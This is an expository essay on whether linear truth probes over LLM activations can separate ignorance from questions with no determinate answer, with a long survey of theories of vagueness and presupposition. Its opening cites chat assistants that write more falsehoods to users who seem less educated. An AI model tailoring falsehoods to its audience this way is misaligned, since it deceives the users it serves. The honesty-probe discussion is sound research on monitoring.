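# Can internal truth probes separate model ignorance from questions with no determinate answer?

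## What is a truth probe, and in what ways can a question fail to have an answer?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. What a model writes can differ from what it internally treats as true. For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an experiment in which chat assistants wrote more falsehoods after reading the biography of a less educated user. Researchers have therefore tried to examine a model's internal state instead of relying on its words. A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and estimates from them whether the sentence is true. It becomes an honesty probe when used to check whether a model's statements match its internal state.

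Researchers usually train truth probes on sentences that are plainly true or plainly false. People also ask about many things that are neither, and it is unclear what a probe's score means in those cases.

### From a sentence to a score

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each layer computes updates and adds them to the lists. Some updates carry information from one token to another, and others transform each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. A single sentence has many activations, so a probe builder has to pick a layer and a token position.

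Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which activations to use. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two prompts that differed in one city name, so that one ended with a true sentence about Canada and the other with a false one. Then they copied activations from the run with the true sentence into the run with the false one, and looked for places where this pushed the model's output towards "TRUE". One such place was the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence, in the middle layers, and they took their activations from there.

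Training is simple after that. The researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled sentences through the model ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam", false) and records the activation for each. In the plainest method, the probe's direction θ is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

For a new sentence with activation x, the score is σ(θ·x). The projection θ·x measures how far x lies along the direction, and the logistic function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall average from all activations, which puts the threshold at a projection of zero, or a score of 0.5. Many other researchers find the direction by logistic regression, which looks for the best dividing line between the two groups.

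Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands, with the true sentences averaging (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The direction is then (2, 0), so the second entry doesn't affect the score. A new sentence at (1.5, 3) has a projection of 3 and a score of about 0.95, so the probe classifies it as true.

Probes of this kind transfer well to new topics. Directions that Marks and Tegmark fitted only to comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") separated true from false Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the larger models. The direction also tracks more than how probable a text is, since probes they trained on probable versus improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentence tends to be the improbable one. But their main datasets contained only simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements, so they acknowledge that they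 can't distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. If three true sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning.

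AUROC depends only on how a probe's scores rank the sentences, so a probe that scored every true sentence 0.51 and every false one 0.49 would still have a perfect AUROC of 1. The calculation also requires labeling every item positive or negative, which excludes sentences that are neither true nor false. A probe with an excellent AUROC may therefore give scores near 0.5 whose meaning nobody has tested.

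### Decoding a property does not show that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that someone can extract a property from the activations, but not that the model uses that property. Early work largely assumed that it does, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). The probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property in the training sentences, or the information may be left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues recommend retraining the probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. That guards against a spurious success, but it does not show whether the model uses the property.

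To test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, researchers change the activation and watch the output. In amnesic probing, they delete the activation's component along that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark instead added the direction to the activations for false sentences and subtracted it from those for true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-averages direction from sentences about cities and their negations moved the model's verdict on false sentences 85% of the way to its verdict on true ones. A logistic-regression direction from the same data moved it only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the test sentences about equally well.

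Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a truth probe and by their influence on the model's True/False answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random sets. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in an image model that counts objects, middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them.

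An honesty probe is meant to detect what the model treats as true, so it matters whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no single direction captures, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

### Five ways to lack an answer

| Situation | Example | What would remove the difficulty | Useful response |
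|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | When did a certain village get its first post office? | More facts | Look it up |
| Nobody has the fact yet | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? (asked in 2025) | A discovery | Say that it is an open problem |
| The word is vague | Is a man of 178 cm tall? | A stipulation | Say that no answer is uniquely right |
| The wording is ambiguous or leaves something out | When did *The Office* end? | A clarification | Ask what was meant |
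| The presupposition is false | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | A corrected premise | Reject the premise |

The post office and the Riemann hypothesis are cases of ignorance, because the question has a determinate answer that the model lacks. Tallness, *The Office* and the leopards seem to be cases of indeterminacy. Epistemicists, who think vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can locate, would count tallness as ignorance too.

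The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how a question can change category. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and for more than 160 years nobody could prove it (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On the usual view of mathematics, the hypothesis had been true all along. For a model whose training ended in 2025, the question changed from one that nobody could answer to one with a known answer that the model lacks, although the model's parameters did not change. Such a model may well carry an outdated internal mark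 for "unsolved problem", learned from its training text.

No discovery will settle whether a man of 178 cm is tall. One clothing firm may decide that "tall" starts at 180 cm and another may choose 175 cm, but both are stipulating a cutoff rather than discovering one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish this vagueness from ambiguity. "Tall" has one meaning with no sharp boundary, while "harmful" has several distinct meanings, such as physical, emotional and reputational harm. A word can be both ambiguous and vague, since even after a speaker specifies emotional harm, some cases will be borderline.

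Strictly, a question is ambiguous if its wording has two or more meanings, and underspecified if it leaves out information needed to fix an answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *The Office*, the name of both a British and an American series, which ended in different years. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the case of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. It also cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries are ambiguous in ways like these. An ambiguous question can still have a single answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* notes that "the tallest building in the world" may pick out the same building whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip.

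The leopard example comes from the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). The question falsely assumes that leopards fly, so more information about flight speeds would not help answer it.

Existing test sets use somewhat different categories. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) lists six reasons for a model to decline to answer: an unknown answer, a false premise, stale information, subjectivity, missing context and unclear intent. It has no separate category for vagueness. Because the benchmark is designed to test whether the model declines at all, it puts an unsolved problem and the winged leopards under the same label.

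### Why the difference matters in use

Each response in the table wastes effort or does harm when used for the wrong problem. A search engine cannot find out which *Office* a user had in mind, and asking a user to rephrase a clear question about a post office doesn't help. A confident answer to a question with no uniquely right answer is a failure that is harder to notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". Whether a book qualifies depends on what counts as a depiction, and a bare yes or no from the model settles that without showing where the line was drawn.

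Asking a model why it cannot answer has so far been unreliable. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models either answer a question, declare it defective, or declare it beyond their own abilities. They scored each kind of declaration with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 at identifying defective questions and 4.0 at identifying questions beyond its abilities. On mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering scored 0.0 at identifying questions beyond its abilities, while the version without long reasoning scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning leads models to assume a solution exists, and so to declare the question defective when they fail to find one. None of the 18 is among the strongest models of late 2026, and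 newer ones may do better. Still, results like these are a good reason to look in the activations for the distinction between defective questions and questions beyond the model's abilities.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, which roughly resemble ignorance and indeterminacy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with few written texts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, and no further information can reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, where nothing a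 model could learn would improve on predicting a 50% chance of heads.

The mapping fails. The coin is a clear case of aleatoric uncertainty, but it belongs to none of the five situations because the question about its chances has an exact answer, one half. The question about the village post office is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty. The Riemann hypothesis in 2025 was epistemic in the sense that nothing about it was random, yet no amount of existing text would have supplied the proof.

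Ambiguity is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that even a perfect model could not tell which reading the user intended. Kirchhof and colleagues object that a chatbot can ask the user. The reply removes the supposedly irreducible uncertainty, so whether it counts as reducible depends on when the conversation stops. The objection seems right insofar as "irreducible" was meant to describe the question itself. Vagueness fits the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty even less well, because the man's height is not random and measuring it more precisely would not settle the question. The question about winged leopards need not involve any uncertainty, because a model can be certain that no such animal exists.

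Another weakness of the division, which bears directly on probes, is that we cannot tell from a single predicted probability which kind of uncertainty a learner has. A common formula splits total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each hypothesis the learner still considers possible (aleatoric) and the disagreement between those hypotheses (epistemic). A learner who is sure that a coin is fair has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. A learner who is sure that the coin has two identical faces, but cannot tell whether they are heads or tails, also has one bit, all of it epistemic. Both predict heads with probability 0.5.

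### One middling score, five explanations

A truth probe also gives a single number, and it works on statements, so a tester has to turn each question into a candidate answer. A score of 0.5 fits five plausible explanations. The fact may have been absent from the model's training text, so that the model's activation leans neither way. For an open problem, the training text may have contained arguments on both sides. People call men of 178 cm tall about as often as they deny it, which could leave the activation in the middle. "*The Office* ended in 2013" is true of the American series and false of the British one, and the two readings could cancel out. A sentence about winged leopards may resemble neither the true nor the false sentences in the probe's training set.

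Sentences can have very different activations and still get the same truth score. In the two-entry example, sentences at (0, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5) all score exactly 0.5 because the direction (2, 0) gives the second entry zero weight. A real activation has thousands of entries, so two sentences can differ in thousands of directions without any effect on the truth score. Ignorance and indeterminacy might well differ along one of these directions, or they might equally look alike throughout the model. A middling truth score is compatible with both possibilities.

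## What do the main theories of indeterminacy say about such sentences?

Some philosophers think the question "Is a man of 178 cm tall?" has an answer that nobody can find out, which would make it a case of ignorance, while others think it has no answer. To compare their views, suppose we know that a man measures exactly 178 cm, and that the reasonable cut-offs for "tall" are the eight whole numbers from 175 to 182 cm. Anyone at or above the cut-off counts as tall. The man is then tall on four of the cut-offs (175, 176, 177 and 178) and not tall on the other four.

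### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that exactly one of the eight cut-offs is correct and that nobody can know which. The best-known defence is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994), which argues that there is a single grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. If the correct cut-off for "tall" is 177, the man is tall, and if it is 179, he isn't. Either way, "He is tall" is true or false, and ordinary logic still applies. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1995) describes how epistemicists attribute the usual signs of indeterminacy, hesitation and disagreement, to people's ignorance of where the boundary lies.

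Williamson's main argument for this position rests on two principles, which *Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr, 2005) sets out. A statement that P is true if and only if P, and false if and only if not P. Suppose that "He is tall" is neither true nor false. Since the statement isn't true, he is not tall, and since it isn't false, it is not the case that he is not tall. This is a contradiction, so the statement must be true or false. Anyone who wants a truth-value gap here has to give up one of the principles or change the logic.

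We still need to explain why nobody can find the cut-off. Pelletier describes a simple explanation for heaps, which is that nobody can discern the addition of one grain. We don't know that the pile is a heap just before the boundary, because it isn't one yet, so we can't know it just after the boundary either. This explanation works for piles judged by eye, but not for the man, because we already know his height to the centimetre.

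An ordinary margin-for-error principle does not help either. According to that principle, a person knows that P only if P also holds in all sufficiently similar situations. But if the cut-off is 177, then a man of 178 cm is tall in every possible situation, and there is no similar situation where the claim fails. Dorr makes the same point about the claim that 100 grains can make a heap. Williamson therefore varies what the words mean and holds the man's height fixed:

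1. Suppose the cut-off is in fact 177, so that "He is tall" is true.
2. The cut-off depends on how the whole community uses "tall". If people had used the word slightly more sparingly, the cut-off would have been 179, and no speaker would have noticed the difference.
3. In that situation, someone who made the same judgment about the same man, in the same words, would have been wrong.
4. Knowledge requires safety from error. People don't know something if they could easily have been wrong in judging as they did.
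5. So a speaker who judges that the man is tall does not know it, although the judgment is true.

The argument also works if the cut-off is 179 and the speaker judges that he is not tall. It doesn't work for a man of 210 cm, because no slight change in usage would move the cut-off that far. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson calls a truth definite, very roughly, when this kind of obstacle does not block knowledge of it. Oddly, the obstacle seems to attach to words rather than to their meanings. "Furze" and "gorse" are synonyms, but people could easily have come to use one slightly differently from the other. So "All and only furze is furze" seems definite, while "All and only furze is gorse" does not.

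Many people find it hard to believe that usage could make the cut-off 177 rather than 178. The example shows why, since its cut-offs split four against four. Dorr reports that Williamson treats falsehood as the default in a tie, so a man would not be tall if usage favoured neither "tall" nor "not tall". Dorr wonders whether some ties are unbreakable, for instance when a name such as "Kilimanjaro" is related in the same way to two things it might name.

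Other critics attack the epistemicist explanation of our ignorance. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that sharp cut-offs exist, but argue that Williamson's safety principle doesn't explain why we can't know where they are. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles don't govern every case of inexact knowledge, because Williamson's argument for them fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all close cases. An epistemicist could accept these criticisms and still believe in a hidden cut-off, but would need another reason to think it is unknowable.

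Epistemicists and their opponents also expect different behavior from omniscient speakers. In Dorr's simplified version of a case from Williamson, each member of a group of cooperative, omniscient speakers is told to say "Yes" if and only if a certain pile is a heap. If they all obey, they all give the same answer, which suggests that there was a fact to know. Dorr replies that if it is indeterminate whether the pile is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether any of them has obeyed, so we have no reason to expect them all to react the same way.

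Hesitation is weak evidence of ignorance for a similar reason. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a speaker who has to hoot or yelp to tell her partner about each fruit tree she finds. For some trees, the two calls carry nearly equal risks of misleading the partner, so the choice is hard even though she isn't missing any facts about the tree.

### Supervaluationism

A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague word precise. The example has eight, one for each cut-off. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) proposed, very roughly, that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on all ways of making it completely precise. Such a sentence is supertrue, and a sentence that is false on all sharpenings is superfalse. "He is tall" is true on four sharpenings and false on the other four, so it is neither true nor false.

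"He is tall or he is not tall" is supertrue, though neither half is. The first half is true on cut-offs 175 to 178 and the second half on 179 to 182, so the whole sentence is true on all eight. "He is tall and he is not tall" is false on all eight. Classical logic holds on each sharpening, so every classical logical truth is supertrue.

Supervaluationists add the operator "determinately" to state that a case is borderline. "He is determinately tall" is true if and only if "He is tall" is true on every admissible sharpening. A man of 182 cm is determinately tall and a man of 174 cm is determinately not tall. The borderline man is neither, so "He is determinately tall or determinately not tall" is false even though "He is tall or not tall" is true.

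Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, object that a true "or" sentence should have a true half. They write that when someone describes a patch on the border between red and pink as "pink or red", it is natural to ask which, and there is no answer. A similar problem arises for "There is a whole number n such that a man of n cm is not tall and a man of n + 1 cm is". The sentence is supertrue because every sharpening has a cut-off somewhere. But each instance, such as "A man of 177 cm is not tall and a man of 178 cm is", is true on at most one of the eight sharpenings.

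Braun and Sider's own example shows that intuitions about the disjunction are less steady than the complaint suggests. James Bond's captor makes him draw a card to decide how he will die, by a bull if the card is red and by poison if it is pink. Bond can fight bulls and carries an antidote. He draws a card on the border between red and pink and is relieved, reasoning that it is pink or red and that he will survive either way. The disjunction sounds acceptable here, at least until someone asks how the captor will classify the card.

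Supervaluationists can also point out that the pattern is coherent and familiar. Égré and Ripley (2024), in *Probabilistic consequence relations*, compare preserving truth on all sharpenings with preserving probability 1. For arguments that may have several conclusions, only one of which needs to hold, the two notions give the same logic. In both, "p or not p" can hold without either p or not-p holding. Before a coin toss, for example, "heads or not heads" has probability 1 and neither half does. The comparison makes the pattern easier to understand but is uncomfortable for supervaluationists, because in the coin case one half is true and we don't know which.

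Dorr uses this structure to argue, without mentioning truth, that we are ignorant after all. The man is tall or he is not tall. We don't know that he is, and we don't know that he isn't. So either he is tall and we don't know it, or he isn't and we don't know it, and either way we are ignorant of something. A supervaluationist has to accept the first premise. The best response seems to be that the conclusion is another true disjunction in which neither half is true. On this response, we are ignorant of "something", but there is no determinate truth we have missed.

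A more technical objection is that equating truth with supertruth conflicts with the principle that "He is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. The left side is false on every sharpening, because the sentence is not supertrue, but the right side is true on four. The principle therefore fails on those four, so it is not supertrue. This lets supervaluationists avoid Williamson's argument for bivalence, but Braun and Sider think the principle is part of what "true" means. Supervaluationists such as Rosanna Keefe, in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), keep a weaker connection, on which "He is tall" and "'He is tall' is true" each follow from the other. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) instead defends a version of the theory without truth-value gaps, and argues that Williamson was wrong to claim that such a version collapses into an epistemic view.

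### Combining eight verdicts into one

In November 2026, List, Egré and Dietrich, in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treated the sharpenings as if they were members of a committee. Each one gives a classical verdict on every sentence, and a rule combines the verdicts into an overall one. They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
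- Whatever follows classically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- If all sharpenings agree about everything, their verdict stands.
- The overall status of a sentence depends only on the verdicts about that sentence.
- Every sharpening makes a difference in at least some situation.

The proof concerns which groups of sharpenings are sufficient to make a sentence true overall. Suppose two groups are each sufficient, and p is true on exactly the sharpenings in the first group and q on exactly those in the second. Then p and q are both true overall, so "p and q" must be too. But "p and q" is true only on the sharpenings the two groups share, so that overlap must also be sufficient. Repeating this leads to a smallest sufficient group, which must contain all eight sharpenings because every sharpening has to matter.

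If we also require every sentence to be true or false, no rule meets all the conditions. Dropping the condition that every sharpening matters leaves only "dictatorships", in which one sharpening determines whether each sentence is true. List and colleagues identify this with epistemicism, where one cut-off is correct and the others are irrelevant. The theorem doesn't identify the correct cut-off. It also requires finitely many sharpenings, whereas a more realistic version of the example would have infinitely many cut-offs because height varies continuously. The characterisation of supervaluationism would still hold in that version, but the characterisation of dictatorship would not.

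The same framework includes subvaluationism, on which a sentence is true if at least one sharpening makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. "The man is tall" and "The man is not tall" are then both true, although "The man is tall and not tall" is still only false.

Another option is majority voting, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on most sharpenings. This works well for one vague word. A man of 179 cm counts as tall because he is tall on five of the eight cut-offs, while a man of 177 cm, who is tall on only three, does not. Only our man, who is tall on four, produces a tie. With two vague words, however, majority voting can count two sentences as true and their conjunction as false. If there are three sharpenings, and "He is tall" is true on 1 and 2 while "He is thin" is true on 1 and 3, both sentences count as true. But "He is tall and thin" is true only on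 sharpening 1, so it counts as false.

The theorem sets out the options well, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the fourth condition. Defenders of many-valued logic reject that condition because they want the status of "tall or not tall" to depend on the statuses of "tall" and "not tall".

### Many-valued logics

Strong Kleene logic adds a third value, "neither". Negation swaps true and false and leaves "neither" unchanged. The rules for "and" and "or" are as follows, and the order of A and B makes no difference.

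| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | neither | neither | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
| neither | false | false | neither |
| false | false | false | false |

In strong Kleene logic, if "He is tall" is neither true nor false, then so are "He is not tall", "He is tall or not tall" and "He is tall and not tall". Any sentence built entirely from parts that are neither true nor false is itself neither, so the logic has no logical truths.

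Fuzzy logic replaces the third value with a scale of degrees from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). On the standard rules,

not A = 1 − A

A and B = min(A, B)

A or B = max(A, B)

If "He is tall" is true to degree 0.5, so is "He is not tall". Then "tall or not tall" is max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, and "tall and not tall" is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. So the law of excluded middle fails, and a contradiction is half true.

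Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, a many-valued system that also has minimum and maximum, has a second pair of connectives that avoids this result:

A strong-and B = max(0, A + B − 1)

A strong-or B = min(1, A + B)

Now "tall or not tall" has degree min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and "tall and not tall" has degree max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, just as in classical logic. But "He is tall and he is tall" also has degree 0, although it only repeats a half-true sentence.

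A deeper problem affects any rule that computes the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts. Suppose a second man, 177 cm in height, is tall on three of the eight cut-offs, and a sentence's degree is the proportion of cut-offs that make it true. "The shorter man is tall" then has degree 0.375, while "The taller man is tall" and "The taller man is not tall" both have degree 0.5. "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" should have degree 0, because no cut-off makes it true, but "Both men are tall" should have degree 0.375. No single rule can give both results, because the inputs are 0.375 and 0.5 each time. The minimum rule gives 0.375 for both conjunctions, which is wrong for the first, and Łukasiewicz's strong "and" gives 0 for both, which is wrong for the second. Fine calls such links between borderline claims penumbral connections. Supervaluationism preserves them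 because it applies the same cut-off to both men.

Defenders can deny that contradictions about borderline cases are plainly false. As Braun and Sider acknowledge, people do sometimes describe a borderline pile as "not a heap, and not not a heap either". Defenders can also reply that degrees of truth are not proportions of cut-offs, but then it is hard to see what determines them. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, asks where a value such as 0.3 would come from, and objects that "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise claim.

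### Semantic nihilism

Braun and Sider agree with supervaluationists that usage leaves "tall" with many equally good candidate meanings, but they draw a more radical conclusion, which they call semantic nihilism. They argue that a sentence needs a unique meaning to be true or false, and that sentences with vague words don't have one. On this view, neither "A man of 220 cm is tall" nor the claim about our man is true or false, and the same goes for almost everything anyone says in English.

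To explain why people can still communicate, they call a sentence approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of resolving its vagueness. Approximate truth has the same structure as supertruth, but they don't identify it with truth. Speakers normally ignore vagueness and treat approximately true sentences as true, which does no harm because the differences between the candidate meanings rarely matter. In borderline cases, however, the vagueness is hard to ignore, so speakers tend to avoid both "Five piled stones are a heap" and its negation.

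The theory avoids the problem with "true", since every instance of "'P' is true if and only if P" is approximately true. "Pink or red" is approximately true as well, and Braun and Sider say that speakers still resist it because it draws attention to its own vagueness. One objection is that the theory is untrue by its own standard. They accept this and reply that it is approximately true, which is as good as anything else people assert. That seems coherent, though it means using "approximately true" for most of the purposes "true" was meant to serve.

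For the man of 178 cm, the theories give the following verdicts.

| Theory | "He is tall" | "Tall or not tall" | "Tall and not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | true or false, unknowably | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | true | false |
| Subvaluationism | both | true | false |
| Strong Kleene | neither | neither | neither |
| Fuzzy, minimum and maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz, strong connectives | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
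| Semantic nihilism | neither | neither, but approximately true | neither, but approximately false |

How confident someone should be in "He is tall" is a further matter, which these verdicts alone do not settle.

### Higher-order vagueness

The list of eight cut-offs seems too exact. A man of 182 cm is determinately tall because he is tall on all eight, but a man of 181 cm is borderline because he is tall on only seven. It is implausible that borderline cases stop so abruptly. The boundary between clear and borderline cases seems to be vague too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

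*How to Resist Epistemicism* (MacFarlane, 2019) explains why this helps epistemicists. A theory with truth-value gaps still needs a sharp boundary between people we can truly call tall and everyone else. A theory with degrees of truth needs one between sentences true to degree 1 and sentences true to any lesser degree. Nobody knows where those boundaries are either. If every theory has hidden boundaries, the usual reason for rejecting epistemicism is gone, and we might as well keep classical logic.

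Keefe replies on behalf of supervaluationism that "admissible sharpening" is itself vague. Suppose it is unclear whether a cutoff of 182 cm belongs on the list of admissible sharpenings. If it does, a man of 181 cm is borderline, and if it doesn't, he is determinately tall. "He is determinately tall" is then itself borderline. Logicians represent this by giving each sharpening its own list of admissible sharpenings, so that "determinately p" can be true at one and not at another. In 1999 Williamson presented, but did not endorse, an argument that any sentence vague at the second level is vague at every higher level. *How vagueness could cut out at any order* discusses this argument, and *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* finds it unpersuasive. Even if the levels go on forever, describing them in precise mathematics seems to reintroduce a sharp boundary at the end.

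Braun and Sider treat "legitimate candidate meaning" as vague, like "tall", so on their view claims about the exact set of candidates are at best approximately true. Epistemicists can explain such higher-order vagueness more easily. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, says that his explanation of our ignorance predicts it. If slight shifts in usage would move the cut-off for "tall", they would also move the height at which a judgment that someone is tall becomes safe enough to be knowledge, so speakers can't know exactly where their knowledge begins.

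MacFarlane wants to do without hidden boundaries. Imagine eleven apples with diameters from 52 to 92 mm. The meaning of "large" lets a speaker ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples". Usually the speaker has no exact threshold in mind, so hearers cannot be expected to recognise one. A threshold that nobody can know would contribute nothing to communication. On MacFarlane's account, speakers share constraints instead. Once everyone accepts that the 84 mm apple is large, anything at least as big counts as large for the rest of the conversation. This narrows the options without reducing anyone's ignorance, because there was no correct threshold to be ignorant of. The account is an attractive picture of conversation, but it needs a new explanation of what assertions do, since some would change the constraints without adding any facts.

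### False presuppositions

"The present king of France is bald" also seems to have no good answer, but vagueness is not the problem. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell pointed out that if we listed all the bald things and then all the things that are not bald, the king would be on neither list. Russell nevertheless denied that there is a gap. On his analysis, the sentence means that there is exactly one present king of France and that whoever is king is bald. In symbols, with K for being king of France and B for being bald,

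∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

France has no king, so "The king of France is bald" is false. "The king of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false, or that it is not the case that France has exactly one king and he is bald, which is true. The second reading is the actual negation of the original sentence, so classical logic still holds.

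P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that this misdescribes what speakers do. Someone who says today that the king of France is wise takes for granted, but does not assert, that France has a king. Because France has no king, the question whether the remark is true or false does not arise. The words still have a meaning, since people could have used them in the seventeenth century to say something true or false about Louis XIV.

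Bas van Fraassen formalized this idea in the 1960s, and Fine cites his work. On van Fraassen's definition, A presupposes B if A is true or false only when B is true. When a name or description refers to nothing, he considers every way of filling in the missing truth values that is consistent with classical logic. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. "The king of France is bald" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "The king of France is bald or he is not bald" is true on all of them, so it is true.

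The method is the same as Fine's, but the alternatives are arbitrary completions of a description that fits nobody, rather than admissible cut-offs for "tall". The result for the disjunction looks less natural here, because "He is bald or he is not bald" seems to presuppose that there is a king as much as "He is bald" does. Strong Kleene logic, which makes both sentences neither true nor false, fits Strawson's view better.

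The dispute affects how to label even simple sentences, such as "All leopards with wings fly faster than birds". In standard classical logic, "All F are G" is true whenever there are no Fs, so this sentence is true. On Strawson's approach, it would be neither true nor false. If we read it as also implying that winged leopards exist, it is false. On all three analyses, the useful response is to reject the premise that winged leopards exist.

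### Ambiguity

An ambiguous sentence has several meanings, each of which may be determinate. Someone who says that *The Office* ended in 2013 and means the American series says something true, and a listener who thinks of the British one has misunderstood. Both propositions have truth values, so a truth-value gap appears only if we try to assign the wording a single truth value before anyone has chosen a reading.

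Philosophers disagree about the truth value of an ambiguous sentence. Braun and Sider hold that it is neither true nor false until someone disambiguates it, and describe this as the dominant view. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis considers reasoning by people who have failed to notice an ambiguity. He asks whether a sentence is true on some disambiguation and whether it is false on some disambiguation. "*The Office* ended in 2013" can be both, so on his approach it has two truth values rather than none.

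Undetected ambiguity can also spoil an argument that looks valid. In Braun and Sider's example, the premises are that all bats have wings and that the baseball player Barry Bonds swung a bat, and the conclusion is that he swung something with wings. If "bat" has the same meaning in both premises, at least one of them is false. Both are true only if the meaning changes between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

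A rule that combines the readings does not always produce a gap. "*The Office* has ended" is true of both series, so it is true on every reading even though the name is ambiguous. When the readings disagree, someone may have to choose between them. List and colleagues recount a nineteenth-century case in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Whale oil was fish oil on a colloquial meaning of "fish" that covers sea creatures in general, but not on the scientific meaning. Supervaluating over the two meanings would have left the claim that whale oil was fish oil neither true nor false. The court adopted the colloquial meaning and ruled for the inspector.

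In these models, vague and ambiguous expressions both have several candidate meanings, but the candidates differ in kind. Braun and Sider note that the meanings of an ambiguous word fall into a few separate groups, and that speakers have to learn each group individually and have one of them in mind when they use the word. So a person who mentions *The Office* can usually tell us which series they meant, but a person who calls someone tall usually can't tell us whether they meant a cut-off of 177 or 178 cm, because they never chose one.

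## How confident should someone be in a claim that has no determinate truth value?

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. On the standard account, rational credences obey the laws of probability, so credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and the credence in a conjunction of two independent claims is the product of the credences in each.

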